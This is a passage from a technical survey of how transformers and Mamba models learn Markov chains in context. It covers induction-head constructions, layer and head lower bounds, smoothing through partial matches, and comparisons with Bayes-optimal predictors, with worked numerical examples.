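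"How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent" proves that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer attention model stores the graph of which token depends on which in the first layer, provided each token depends directly on at most one other. The main step shows that the first layer's gradient measures how much information pairs of tokens carry about each other. A token's direct parent carries at least as much information about it as any more distant ancestor, since information can only be lost from one step to the next. In the two-state chain from the first section, with staying probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the χ²-mutual information, which is the measure used in the proof, is 0.16 for neighbouring tokens and 0.026 for tokens two places apart. The largest entries of the gradient therefore mark the links of the graph, which for a Markov chain are the links to the previous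 token.

This explains why the first layer ends up attending one place back without relying on special properties of two-state chains. The trained models are consistent with this explanation. In one run with ten states and 20 tokens, where the graph linked positions in pairs, the first layer's position weights converged to the graph and the second layer's matching table converged to the identity.

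*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), whose main result concerns how deep a transformer must be for longer contexts, also has a training theorem for chains of order 1. Its network has softmax attention in both layers, but most of it is in place from the start. The second layer already compares the current token with the stored ones, and the feedforward layer already works perfectly. Only the first layer's position weights and one number, the second layer's matching strength, are left to learn. Training takes place in two stages:

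1. Train the position weights with the matching strength fixed and without layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size.
2. Freeze the position weights, restore the normalisation, and train the matching strength.

The final loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most a constant times log(T + 1)/(T + 1)^{cγ} for sequences of length T, so the gap shrinks to zero as the sequences grow. The theorem doesn't specify c, and γ depends on how the chains arise, so the bound doesn't determine how long a sequence must be for a given accuracy. The theorem also requires every transition probability to be positive.

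Chen, Sheen and colleagues, in *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024), keep more of the architecture, including two attention layers with several heads, relative position vectors and a feedforward layer with normalisation. They train it on chains in which each token depends on the last n. They prove that gradient flow on the ordinary loss converges to a generalised induction head that uses features learned with the help of the feedforward layer. Of these results, this is the only full convergence proof for chains of order greater than 1.

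### Which layer learns first

At first sight the analyses disagree about the order in which the two layers learn their parts:

| Analysis | Order | Source of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | second layer, then first | calculated from uniform starting weights |
| Bietti and colleagues | second layer, then first | calculated for a modified transformer |
| Gibson, Cui and Reddy | both from the start, second layer faster | calculated near the unigram predictor |
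| Nichani and colleagues | first layer, then second | training schedule |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | first layer, then second | training schedule |

In the last two rows, the researchers chose to train the first layer first because it makes the proof manageable, so these results don't show which layer learns first. *What One Cannot, Two Can* compares its simplifications to a good choice of starting weights. The second layer in its model can already match tokens at a fixed strength while the first layer trains, and in the minimal model this is the condition under which the first layer begins to favour the previous token. These theorems are therefore compatible with the view that some matching has to come first.

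In Gibson, Cui and Reddy's model, unlike Edelman and colleagues', the first layer starts to learn straight away because it has a direct route to the output. Resampling a token removes the useful correlation on that route, so δ again depends on β and the second layer leads. An ordinary transformer has this route through its residual stream, so on ordinary Markov data both layers should start to learn straight away, with the second ahead.

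Experiments on real transformers have not shown conclusively whether the second layer learns first. Edelman and colleagues report signs that it does in their transformers too, but they call the evidence "not so clear". Attention maps can't make it clearer, because the second layer's map depends on the first layer's output.

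## How many layers and heads longer contexts need

Most of the training proofs cover chains of order 1, where a model only has to match one token. In a chain of order k, it has to find the earlier positions whose k preceding tokens equal the last k tokens of the sequence, and then average the tokens at those positions. (In this section, k is the order of the chain and S is the number of states.)

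In the sequence 1 2 1 2 2 1 3 1 2 1 from the first section, four tokens follow a 1, but a trigram predictor can use only the two that follow "2 1". These are a 2 and a 3, so the raw estimate is (0, 1/2, 1/2).

Rajaraman and colleagues define a kth-order induction head as an attention head whose score for a position is highest exactly when the k tokens before that position match the last k tokens. Because an attention score compares only two vectors, the circuit must first collect k tokens into a single vector at every position. The known constructions do this with more heads, more layers or higher numerical precision.

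### More heads or more layers

An attention-only transformer can predict an order-k Markov chain in context with two layers if the first has k heads, one for each token of the context, as in Varre, Yüce and Flammarion's construction. The second layer's score counts the matching tokens, so a full match beats the best partial match by one unit, however large k is. In Rajaraman and colleagues' version, each vector needs (k+2)S + k + 1 numbers, where S is the number of states. That is 29 numbers for two states and order 8.

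Extra layers can replace the extra heads. With one head per layer, the first layer copies in the previous token, so each position holds two tokens. The second layer copies from two places back, so each position holds four, and the third copies from four places back, so each holds eight. A position has to hold its own token and the k before it, so ⌈log₂(k+1)⌉ layers are enough to collect them, and a final layer does the matching.

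Rajaraman and colleagues put the total at ⌈log₂(k+1)⌉ layers, but this seems to leave out the matching layer. For k = 1 their formula gives one layer, although their order-1 construction uses two. For k = 6 it gives three layers, which a lower bound in the same paper rules out. Adding the matching layer gives ⌈log₂(k+1)⌉ + 1 layers, or five for order 8. The vectors still grow with k, to at most 2k(S+1) + S numbers, because each position stores its context token by token.

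### Writing the context in base 3

Rajaraman and colleagues also found a way to keep the vectors the same size at every order. A single head adds up the context's tokens in one block of S numbers, tripling the weight with each step back.

Suppose k = 2, there are three states, and the last two tokens are a 2 and then a 1. The older token gets a weight of 3 and the recent one a weight of 1, so the block is proportional to (1, 3, 0). A 1 followed by a 2 gives (3, 1, 0), so the sum still depends on the order of the tokens. The weights act like place values in a number, which gives every context its own vector.

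The dot product alone cannot match these vectors. The dot product of (1, 3, 0) with itself is 10, but with (0, 4, 0), the vector for "2 2", it is 12, so the head would attend more to a mismatch than to an exact match. Dividing every vector by its length solves this, because the dot product then equals the cosine similarity, which is 1 only for vectors that point the same way. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It can do the division by length if each vector is joined to a negated copy of itself, because the mean is then zero and the standard deviation is proportional to the length.

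The table compares the current context, "2 1", with six of the nine possible earlier contexts:

| Earlier context (older, recent) | Vector | Cosine similarity | Tokens that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | (1, 3, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 2 | (0, 4, 0) | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | (0, 3, 1) | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | (3, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | (4, 0, 0) | 0.32 | 1 |
| 3, 1 | (1, 0, 3) | 0.10 | 1 |

A context with more matching tokens can have a lower similarity. The context "1 2" matches neither token but scores far above "3 1", which matches the most recent one. The construction therefore predicts well only if the softmax is sharp enough to give negligible weight to everything except exact matches.

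That takes a large multiplier, because near matches score almost as high as exact ones. To give an exact match 100 times the attention of "2 2", the model must multiply the similarities by about 90. With the base-3 code, getting the same ratio over the closest mismatch takes a multiplier of about 1,300 at order 3 and 14,000 at order 4, and each further token raises it about ninefold. With one head per token, a multiplier of 4.6 is enough at any order.

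The precision needed grows more slowly, because an exponentially large number takes only linearly many digits to write down. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that about log T + k bits per number are enough to keep the error on the order of 1/T for sequences of length T, although they do not work out the rounding errors in their proof.

### From three layers to two

The matching step needs two versions of the base-3 block. At the current position, the block must cover the last k tokens, including the current one. At an earlier position, it must cover the k tokens before that position, because the token there is the one to average. Rajaraman and colleagues compute each version in its own layer and match them in a third.

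The two blocks do not depend on each other, so two heads in the same layer can compute them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* starts from this observation and then removes the second head as well. The remaining head computes the block for the preceding tokens, and the feedforward layer after it computes the other.

Suppose the sequence ends in 3 2 1 and k is 2. The tokens before the final 1 are 3 and 2, so the head produces a block proportional to (0, 1, 3), but the matching step needs (1, 3, 0).

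1. Find the oldest token, here the 3. Its weight is larger than all the other weights together, so its entry is at least 3 and every other entry is at most 1. Subtracting 2 from each entry and replacing negative results with zero leaves (0, 0, 1). Normalisation makes the surviving entry exactly 1 in every case.
2. Triple the original block to (0, 3, 9) and subtract 9 times the result of step 1, which gives (0, 3, 0).
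3. Add the current token, which is still in the residual stream, to get (1, 3, 0).

The same steps work for any order k, with 3^k in place of 9. Two layers with one head each can therefore represent the predictor for a chain of any order, if the numbers are precise enough.

| Construction | Attention layers | Heads in first layer | Numbers per vector | For S = 2, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head per token | 2 | k | (k+2)S + k + 1 | 29 |
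| Doubling | ⌈log₂(k+1)⌉ + 1 | 1 | at most 2k(S+1) + S | at most 50 |
| Base 3, three layers | 3 | 1 | 6S + 3 | 15 |
| Base 3, two heads | 2 | 2 | 6S + 3 | 15 |
| Base 3, one head | 2 | 1 | 6S + 3 | 15 |

The last three rows leave out the negated copies, which double the length of the vector. The constructions in those rows require feedforward layers and layer normalisation, which the first two constructions do not.

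### Why one layer is not enough

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves the limit for one-layer models. In its task, the model must copy the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. If a one-layer model with h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits per number always gets this right on sequences of length n, then h·m·p must grow at least in proportion to n. With two layers, a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector size and about log n bits per number are enough. The paper calls the one-layer model "exponentially larger" because n is exponentially larger than log n. This result does not involve the order of the Markov chain.

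The proof uses the model to send messages. Alice has a string of bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice does not know which one, so she has to send as many bits as the string contains. In the proof, Alice's bits fill every second position of a sequence. Bob puts a question mark directly before the bit he wants and zeros in the other gaps, and the sequence ends with a question mark. The correct output is then the bit Bob wants.

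In a one-layer model, each earlier token's score and value depend only on that token, its position and the final token. Alice can therefore add up her tokens' contribution to each head without knowing where Bob put his question mark. She sends Bob the totals, which take roughly h·m·p bits, and he adds his own tokens' contribution and finishes the calculation. Bob can recover any bit of Alice's string this way, so the totals must contain at least as many bits as the string. He also computes everything after the attention layer, so a larger feedforward layer doesn't help. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of transformer constructions, reports that a similar argument applies to recognising balanced brackets.

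Rajaraman and colleagues prove a version for counting. A one-layer model with H heads and vectors of d numbers that estimates the trigram probabilities of every sequence to within 1/(3T) must satisfy

$$2pH+dp+2\;\ge\;\frac{T}{3}.$$

(They call the predictor a conditional 3-gram, which by their own definition would use three preceding tokens, but the proof uses only two.)

These bounds do not explain why the one-layer models of Edelman and colleagues never noticeably beat the unigram predictor, even on chains of order 1. With one head, 16 numbers per vector and 32 bits per number, the left side of the inequality is 578, so the theorem rules out nothing for sequences shorter than about 1,700 tokens, and those experiments used sequences of 100. Sanford and colleagues let the model compute queries, keys and values with any function, whereas a real attention layer uses linear maps. The models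 probably failed because of this restriction to linear maps or because of training itself.

### A limit on depth without feedforward layers

Rajaraman and colleagues prove a limit for attention-only models with more than one layer, assuming that the attention pattern in every layer except the last depends only on position, not on the tokens. The constructions with one head per token and with doubling both satisfy this assumption.

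Under the assumption, each position's vector is a fixed linear combination of the tokens. With two states, written as +1 and −1, the vector starts with the token itself and a head in the first layer adds one weighted sum of tokens, which gives two independent combinations. Each further layer with one head can at most double the number. The last layer multiplies the combinations from the current context by those from an earlier one. The resulting score can single out exact matches of k tokens only if there are at least k − 1 combinations, so a model with L layers and one head per layer needs 2^(L−1) ≥ k − 1. A layer with H heads can multiply the number of combinations by at most H + 1, so a two-layer model needs at least k − 2 heads in its first layer.

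| Order k | Least layers, one head each | Layers in the doubling construction | Least first-layer heads, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The paper's introduction gives the minimum depth as ⌈1 + log₂(k − 2)⌉ for k ≥ 3. When k − 2 is a power of two, this is one layer fewer than the theorem implies. The doubling construction is within one layer of the minimum at all four orders in the table.

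The base-3 code avoids this limit because its single weighted sum contains the whole context. But a dot product can't compare two such sums correctly until each has been divided by its norm, which is a nonlinear operation. Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation is critical to keeping the depth constant.

The limit depends on an assumption, which Rajaraman and colleagues checked by training a two-layer model on chains of order 1 and averaging its first-layer attention over 100 sequences of 128 tokens. The head attended to the previous token almost regardless of what the tokens were. At orders 2 and 3, with as many heads as the order, the attention of some heads varied with the sequence. The researchers attribute this to unfinished training and expect an approximate version of the theorem to hold, but they have not proved one. The theorem also covers only one mechanism,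 the kth-order induction head, so an attention-only model that predicted well by another mechanism would not contradict it.

### What trained models reach

On trigram data, the one-head models of Edelman and colleagues did no better than a bigram predictor. Rajaraman and colleagues got much better results with one-head models based on OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained these on two-state chains for up to 25,000 updates and averaged three runs for each order. Two-layer models came close to the optimal loss up to order 4, and three-layer models did so up to order 8, the highest order tested.

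They attribute the difference to longer training, but the architecture could also explain it. Their models had feedforward layers and layer normalisation, while the trigram models of Edelman and colleagues had only attention layers. According to the table above, an attention-only model with one head per layer can form an induction head of at most order 3 with two layers and order 5 with three. The models with feedforward layers and layer normalisation exceeded both limits, as one would expect if those components matter. Nobody has trained the two kinds of model for the same time on the same data to separate the explanations.

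The order-8 result is more impressive for longer sequences, and Rajaraman and colleagues varied the length from 32 to 1,024 tokens. A two-state chain of order 8 has 256 contexts. With 1,024 tokens, each context appears about four times on average, and after four observations the best predictor has an expected loss of 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a uniform guess. With 32 tokens, most contexts are new and a uniform guess is nearly optimal, so a small gap to the optimal loss would mean very little.

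### Do trained models use these circuits?

The construction with one head per token has the clearest support. In the trigram runs of Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, each of the two first-layer heads learned to attend to one context token, while in models with feedforward layers a single head attended to both, as the base-3 construction requires.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* plots the attention of a two-layer, one-head transformer trained on two-state chains of order 3. In the first layer, the weights rise over the three previous positions and drop to zero beyond them. The construction would put 8%, 23% and 69% of the attention on those positions, with the most on the oldest. The second layer's attention closely resembles that of an ideal order-3 induction head.

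The prediction that weights rise with distance is fairly specific. Weights that fell with distance would distinguish the contexts just as well, but would make the oldest token the hardest for the feedforward layer to isolate and remove. But an attention map doesn't show what the feedforward layer computes, and the researchers did not remove or alter parts of the network to test whether the network uses the remaining steps.

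The exact base-3 code is also unlikely at order 8, because rounding would blur the most recent token of the context. The closest mismatch has a cosine similarity only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ below 1, while in 32-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The three-layer models that reached order 8 had vectors of 16 to 64 numbers, so they may have used the spare width to spread the context over several sums, or used the extra layer to collect it in steps.

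Gradient descent may also fail to find good weights even when they exist, and none of the convergence proofs in the previous section covers a model with one head per layer on higher-order chains.

### Counting without attention

Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that reads tokens one at a time and updates a fixed-size table of numbers called its state. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained it on random Markov chains. A single-layer Mamba closely matched the Bayes-optimal predictor for chains of every order they tested. A one-layer transformer failed at the same task, and a two-layer transformer matched the optimal predictor less closely than Mamba did.

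At each step, Mamba updates its state H and reads from it:

$$H_t=a_t\,H_{t-1}+\tilde{x}_t\,b_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=H_t\,c_t.$$

The number a_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state remains. The vectors x̃_t and b_t determine what the model adds to the state, and c_t determines which part it reads out. For a chain of order 1, the state can hold a table of transition counts. Each new token adds 1 to the cell for the pair it forms with its predecessor, and c_t selects the counts for the current token. On the ten-token sequence, the model would read out (0, 3, 1), and its last layers can add 1 to each count, as smoothing requires.

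Bondaschi and colleagues prove that a simplified Mamba can match the smoothed predictor exactly for any number of states. An attention head can't do this by itself because it returns only an average.

To add to the right cell, the model needs both the previous token and the current one. Mamba combines them with a convolution, a weighted sum of the last few tokens. The convolution does the job of the first attention layer in an induction head, so one layer of Mamba contains both halves of the circuit. For a chain of order k, the convolution has to span at least k + 1 tokens. In experiments, models with shorter windows failed, as did a full Mamba without the convolution. A stripped-down version that kept the convolution and little else did as well as the full model.

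The trained weights also fit the construction. In the trained model, a_t stayed close to 1, so the model kept all its counts, and transitions out of other states contributed almost nothing to the readout. In a further experiment, a special token marked each switch to a new random chain. The trained model set a_t to 0 at that token, which erased the old counts, and to 1 everywhere else.

The weakness of this method is memory. A two-state chain of order k has 2^k contexts, and the state has to hold counts for all of them. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that for any model that compresses the past into a state of d numbers with p bits each, whatever its depth, predictions within ε of the optimal ones require

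$$d\cdot p\;\ge\;2^k\,(1-3\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

on sufficiently long sequences. Each further token of context doubles the requirement. A transformer avoids this because it keeps a vector for every earlier position and looks for matches only when it needs them, so its memory grows with the length of the sequence instead.

The convolution also helps on ordinary text. Bondaschi and colleagues trained models of about 14.5 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Adding the convolution lowered Mamba's perplexity from 30.68 to 27.55 and a transformer's from 29.28 to 28.67. The benefit seemed to shrink in deeper models, perhaps because other layers can perform the same function.

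## Comparison with the Bayes-optimal predictor: counting, smoothing and partial matches

An attention head returns an average and not counts, so it cannot simply add 1 to each count as the Mamba models do, and a transformer needs another way to reach the Bayes-optimal prediction. For a context of one token and two or three states, the raw average is already close after a hundred tokens. For longer contexts it can be far off, because most contexts come up rarely or never. (As in the previous section, k is the order of the chain and S the number of states.)

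### Too many contexts to count

A Markov chain of order k over S tokens has S^k contexts. With five tokens and order 2 there are 25, and a sequence of 64 tokens contains 62 transitions, or about two and a half per context. A context that has occurred three times has been followed by at most three of the five possible next tokens, and raw counts give the others a probability of zero. At order 5 there are 3,125 contexts, so a sequence of 1,000 tokens leaves at least two thirds of them unseen.

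The designers of older n-gram language models had the same problem with text, and they solved it by smoothing, which moves some probability to events that the counts have missed. Additive smoothing adds a constant α to every count, and the add-one formula is the case α = 1. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes the predictions of all orders up to k:

$$P(j)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\lambda_i\,\hat p_i(j),\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

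Here p̂_i is the raw estimate from the last i tokens, and the weights λ_i are the same for every context. For example, if we treat the ten-token sequence from the first section, 1 2 1 2 2 1 3 1 2 1, as an order-2 problem, the raw estimates are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) from token frequencies, (0, 3/4, 1/4) from the tokens that followed a 1, and (0, 1/2, 1/2) from the tokens that followed "2 1". With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the mixture is (0.100, 0.555, 0.345).

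Katz back-off uses one order at a time. It keeps the estimate from the longest context that has occurred before, and moves to a shorter one only if there is no such occurrence. Had the sequence ended in "2 3", a pair that never occurs earlier, back-off would have used whatever followed the previous 3. (Katz's full method also lowers the counts of seen events slightly, to leave some probability for unseen ones.)

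### Partial matches

An induction head can do something similar by attending less sharply, as D'Angelo and colleagues show in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. Their circuit has one first-layer head per context token, like the earlier constructions, but the second layer's scores stay finite, so partial matches also receive attention. If each matching token adds β to a position's score, the softmax multiplies that position's weight by e^β for each match. The prediction for token j is then

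$$P(j)=\frac{e^{\kappa}/S+\sum_s e^{\beta m_s}\,[x_s=j]}{e^{\kappa}+\sum_s e^{\beta m_s}},$$

where s runs over the positions that have k tokens before them, and m_s is the number of those k tokens that match the current context. The terms with κ come from a special token at the start of the sequence, and they vanish if there isn't one.

With e^β = 3 and no start token, the ten-token sequence gives these weights for the current context "2 1":

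| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two tokens before it | 1 2 | 2 1 | 1 2 | 2 2 | 2 1 | 1 3 | 3 1 | 1 2 |
| Matches | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The weights add up to 28, with 6 for token 1, 13 for token 2 and 9 for token 3. The prediction is (6/28, 13/28, 9/28), or about (0.21, 0.46, 0.32), whereas exact counting gives (0, 1/2, 1/2). The Bayes-optimal answer under the flat prior with independent rows is (1/5, 2/5, 2/5), so the partial matches bring the prediction much closer to optimal.

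D'Angelo and colleagues prove that this estimator is also a mixture over orders. Write γ for e^β − 1, which is 2 here. A position with m matches has weight 3^m = (1 + 2)^m, and expanding the power splits that weight among all the shorter patterns that the position also matches:

| Tokens matched | Share of the mixture | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8/28 | (4/8, 3/8, 1/8) |
| one of the two | 12/28 | (1/6, 3/6, 2/6) |
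| both | 8/28 | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |

Jelinek–Mercer smoothing fixes these shares in advance, but in the attention head they depend on the sequence, because each further exact match adds weight to the last row. If "2 1" had never occurred, that row would have no weight, and the head would back off to shorter patterns without an explicit rule. The head also counts matches on the older token alone, such as the one at position 6, which the classical methods don't use.

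The result can also be read as additive smoothing with uneven constants. Dividing all the weights by γ² = 4 gives the exact counts (0, 1, 1) plus extra counts of (1.5, 2.25, 1.25), whereas the add-one rule would add (1, 1, 1). When the rows of the transition table are independent, this unevenness is noise.

To keep the average extra count equal to α, the scale has to grow with the sequence. D'Angelo and colleagues derive the approximation

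$$e^{\beta}\approx 1+\frac{S}{\left(1+\dfrac{\alpha S^{k+1}}{T-k-1}\right)^{1/k}-1}$$

for a sequence of T tokens. For the ten-token example it gives about 3.5, close to the 3 used above. For five tokens and order 2, it gives 7.7 at a length of 64 and 23.5 at a length of 256. One fixed scale therefore can't suit every length.

### The beginning-of-sequence token

Many language models put a special token at the start of every input, which induction heads can attend to when they find no match. D'Angelo and colleagues show that this token can also supply the constants of additive smoothing.

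In their construction, the start token's vector is spread evenly over all S tokens, so attending to it pulls the prediction towards uniform. The start token's score doesn't depend on the context. If its weight e^κ equals αS times the weight of an exact match, and β is large, the head computes exactly the additive formula. In the ten-token example with α = 1, an exact match weighs 9, so the start token weighs 27, or 9 for each possible next token. Ignoring partial matches, the totals are 9, 18 and 18, so the predicted probabilities are (1/5, 2/5, 2/5).

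Because the start token shares attention with the matches, the prediction now depends on how many matches there are, unlike a plain average. With three states and a flat prior, the start token gets 3/7 of the attention when there are four matches and 3/403 when there are four hundred. If the context is new, the start token gets nearly all the attention and the prediction is uniform, as it should be. The start token's ideal weight relative to an exact match doesn't depend on the length of the sequence.

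Using both mechanisms at once can smooth too much. Keeping e^β = 3 and adding the start token's 27 gives (15/55, 22/55, 18/55), so token 1 has a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.20. On chains with independent rows, a model with a start token predicts best when its attention is sharp enough that partial matches no longer matter.

### What trained models do

D'Angelo and colleagues tested these predictions on chains of order 2 over five tokens, using three kinds of two-layer model. In the constructed model, the weights follow the proof, except for the β values, which are either trained or set by the formula above. The disentangled model has the same layout but learns its weights from scratch. It has no feedforward layers, and each layer appends its output to the vector instead of adding it, which keeps the parts separate and easy to interpret. The standard transformer has 64-dimensional vectors,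 a feedforward layer and layer normalisation. All the models trained for a million updates on batches of 32 sequences, with the loss computed only on the final token.

When the rows were independent and there was no start token, a constructed model with β = 100 predicted as poorly as raw counting on short sequences. With β set by the formula, the constructed model's KL divergence from the true probabilities was close to that of the Bayes-optimal predictor, and trained models did about as well. With a start token, both the β = 100 model and the trained models were nearly optimal.

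The attention weights suggest that the agreement extends to how the models compute their predictions. On sequences of 64 tokens, models trained without a start token spread their attention over full and partial matches. Models trained with a start token attended to it and to the exact matches, as the theory predicts. But the researchers fixed the start token's vector to the neutral one from the proof, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn such a vector by itself.

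### When shorter contexts carry evidence

In natural language, the words that tend to follow a short context, such as "of", are a reasonable guess for what follows a rarer context that ends with it, such as "beautifully of". D'Angelo and colleagues reproduce this with a hierarchical Dirichlet prior. They draw a base distribution over the tokens, then a next-token distribution for each single token, centered on the base, and then one for each pair of tokens, centered on the distribution for the more recent token. A parameter, set to 5 at both levels, controls how close each distribution stays to the one it is centered on.

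The effect is easiest to see in how often two next-token draws agree. If the base distribution is uniform over five tokens, two draws from the same context agree 44% of the time. Draws from different contexts agree 33% of the time if the contexts share only the more recent token, and 20% of the time, the same as chance, if they share only the older one. Partial matches on the recent token now provide evidence about the next token, which additive smoothing ignores.

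All three kinds of model did about equally well on this task and clearly beat additive smoothing with every constant tried. The constructed model had only two trainable numbers, β₁ for the recent token and β₂ for the older one. In the two disentangled models, β₁ ended up larger than β₂, as the agreement rates would suggest. The standard transformer also kept attending to partial matches, although it had a start token.

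But β₂ can't be zero, because only β₂ distinguishes an exact match from a match on the recent token alone. Since the scores add up, a positive β₂ also favours contexts that share only the older token, which the ideal predictor would treat like any other mismatch. So this estimator can't be exactly Bayes-optimal under the hierarchical prior. How far it falls short is unknown, because the ideal prediction has no simple formula here and the researchers compared their models only with additive smoothing. They also did not determine which parameter values minimise the expected loss under either prior.

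### Gaps in bits

Feder and Urbanke measured the gap for chains whose rows share structure by computing the Bayes-optimal predictor numerically. They report the extra loss relative to a predictor that knows the true chain, in bits rather than the nats used so far. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

In one task, each of 16 tokens stands for a hidden pair of values. The first has two possible values and the second has eight, and each follows its own Markov chain. The assignment of tokens to pairs changes with every sequence, so the Bayes-optimal predictor has to average over 259,459,200 possible assignments. A predictor that ignores the pairs has to learn a 16-by-16 transition matrix instead of a 2-by-2 and an 8-by-8 one.

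| Predictor | Extra loss after 1,024 tokens (bits) |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer, two runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformer, both runs | 0.040 |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.038 |

The two-layer models did slightly worse than a predictor that ignores the pairs. The eight-layer models came close to the optimum, but they also had more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

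A second task, which resembles the hierarchical prior, has 64 tokens, and every row is a random distortion of one unknown base distribution. Eight-layer models came within 0.007 bits of the optimum at every tested length up to 64 tokens. The most informative test is a token's first appearance, when the sequence contains no transitions out of it and an induction head has nothing to match. In this situation, for the most distorted rows and after 64 tokens, a predictor based on token frequencies was 0.211 bits worse than the ideal one, and the transformer was 0.012 bits worse. Models used information from other rows only when their training distribution made it useful. Those that Feder and Urbanke trained on rows with no common base predicted almost uniformly when a token first appeared.

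Making the same errors as the Bayes-optimal predictor on unfamiliar data is stronger evidence that a model behaves like it than matching its loss on familiar data. Feder and Urbanke therefore took a two-layer model trained on pairs with a known assignment and shuffled the token labels. Both the model and the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training data kept using the original assignment. After 1,024 tokens, the predictor's extra loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309.

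Feder and Urbanke also measured how much token order, which induction heads exploit, improves prediction. They trained one model on ordinary sequences from the shared-base task and another on shuffled ones, from which it could learn only frequencies. On ordered test sequences with moderately distorted rows, the first model's loss was 0.263 bits lower after 64 tokens. The corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by 0.262 bits, but they caution that agreement in loss does not establish that the network computes a posterior distribution internally.

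### Chains of unknown order

So far every training sequence came from a chain of the same order, so the model could learn that order during training. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained a transformer on sequences, each from a random chain of order 1 or order 3. On new chains of order 1, its predictions matched the bigram statistics of the sequence, and on new chains of order 3 they matched the 4-gram statistics.

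Using 4-gram counts for both order-1 and order-3 chains would be a mistake, even though an order-3 table can represent any order-1 chain. Bayes' rule explains why, and a smaller case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the ten-token sequence came either from independent draws or from an order-1 chain, with even odds and flat priors. Given the first token, the probability of the other nine, averaged over the flat priors, is 1/34,650 under independent draws and 1/10,800 under a chain, so the odds are about 3.2 to 1 in favour of the chain. Weighting the two smoothed predictions by these odds gives (0.21, 0.53, 0.26).

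A more flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over more possible sequences. If the simpler hypothesis is enough to explain the data, it gives them a higher probability, so Bayesian inference favors it. Deora and colleagues call this preference an in-context Occam's razor.

The order can also vary within a single chain. In a variable-order Markov chain, the number of past tokens that matter depends on what those tokens are. In a three-symbol example from Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024), *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning…*, the last symbol is enough if it is b or c, but after an a the symbol before it matters too. This chain needs five rows of probabilities instead of the nine in a full order-2 table. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) draws such a chain as a tree, where each branch goes one token further into the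 past and each leaf holds one row of probabilities.

The ideal predictor has to average over all possible trees. An algorithm from data compression, context-tree weighting, does this efficiently. It estimates the probability of the observed data at every node s of the tree and combines them from the tips down to the root:

$$p^{w}_s=\lambda\,p^{e}_s+(1-\lambda)\prod_q p^{w}_{qs}.$$

Here p^e_s is the probability of the tokens that followed context s if the branch ends there, λ is the prior probability that a branch ends at any given node, and the product covers the contexts that are one symbol longer than s. With λ = 1/2 and contexts of at most one symbol, this is the calculation just done for the ten-token sequence.

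Zhou and colleagues trained transformers on 1,536-token sequences over three symbols, generated from random context trees up to five symbols deep. One-layer models barely beat the unigram predictor. Models with two or more layers followed the context-tree algorithm closely across the whole sequence, and extra layers helped slightly up to about four. Attention-only models did considerably worse, although they do well on chains of fixed order.

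The difference probably comes from the counts. Zhou and colleagues prove that the ideal prediction is a mixture of the smoothed predictions for every context length. The weights depend on how many observations each context has, which a softmax average discards. Their construction recovers this number with heads that also record which token came before each match. In the ten-token sequence, half the tokens are 1s and three fifths of those follow a 2, so "2 1" has occurred 10 × 1/2 × 3/5 = 3 times. A feedforward layer can do this multiplication. For trees of depth D, the full construction has D + 2 layers, and the last D work through the tree one level at a time.

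Two-layer models can't follow all those steps, yet they do nearly as well. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues built the first two attention layers by hand and trained only the final feedforward layer and the output. With the counts available, these models performed much like ordinary two-layer transformers, and they got worse as the researchers removed count information. Apparently, a single feedforward layer can learn good mixture weights from the counts alone.

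### Chains of unknown lag

In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) study sequences in which each token depends on exactly one earlier token. The distance back to that token, called the lag, changes from sequence to sequence and is one, two or three in their main example. The transition matrix stays the same throughout training, so the model can store it in its weights and has to infer only the lag.

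Their three-layer, attention-only construction works as follows.

1. At every position, the first layer compares how well each possible lag explains the token there. With the two-state chain from the first section, suppose the token is a 1, the token before it a 2 and the one before that a 1. Lag 1 gives the token a probability of 0.5 and lag 2 gives it 0.9, so among these two candidates the attention weights are 0.36 and 0.64.
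2. The second layer collects these weights from the whole sequence, using one head per lag so that the records don't overlap.
3. The third layer adds up the weights for each lag and attends to the token at the lag with the highest total. The output layer then applies the stored transition matrix to that token.

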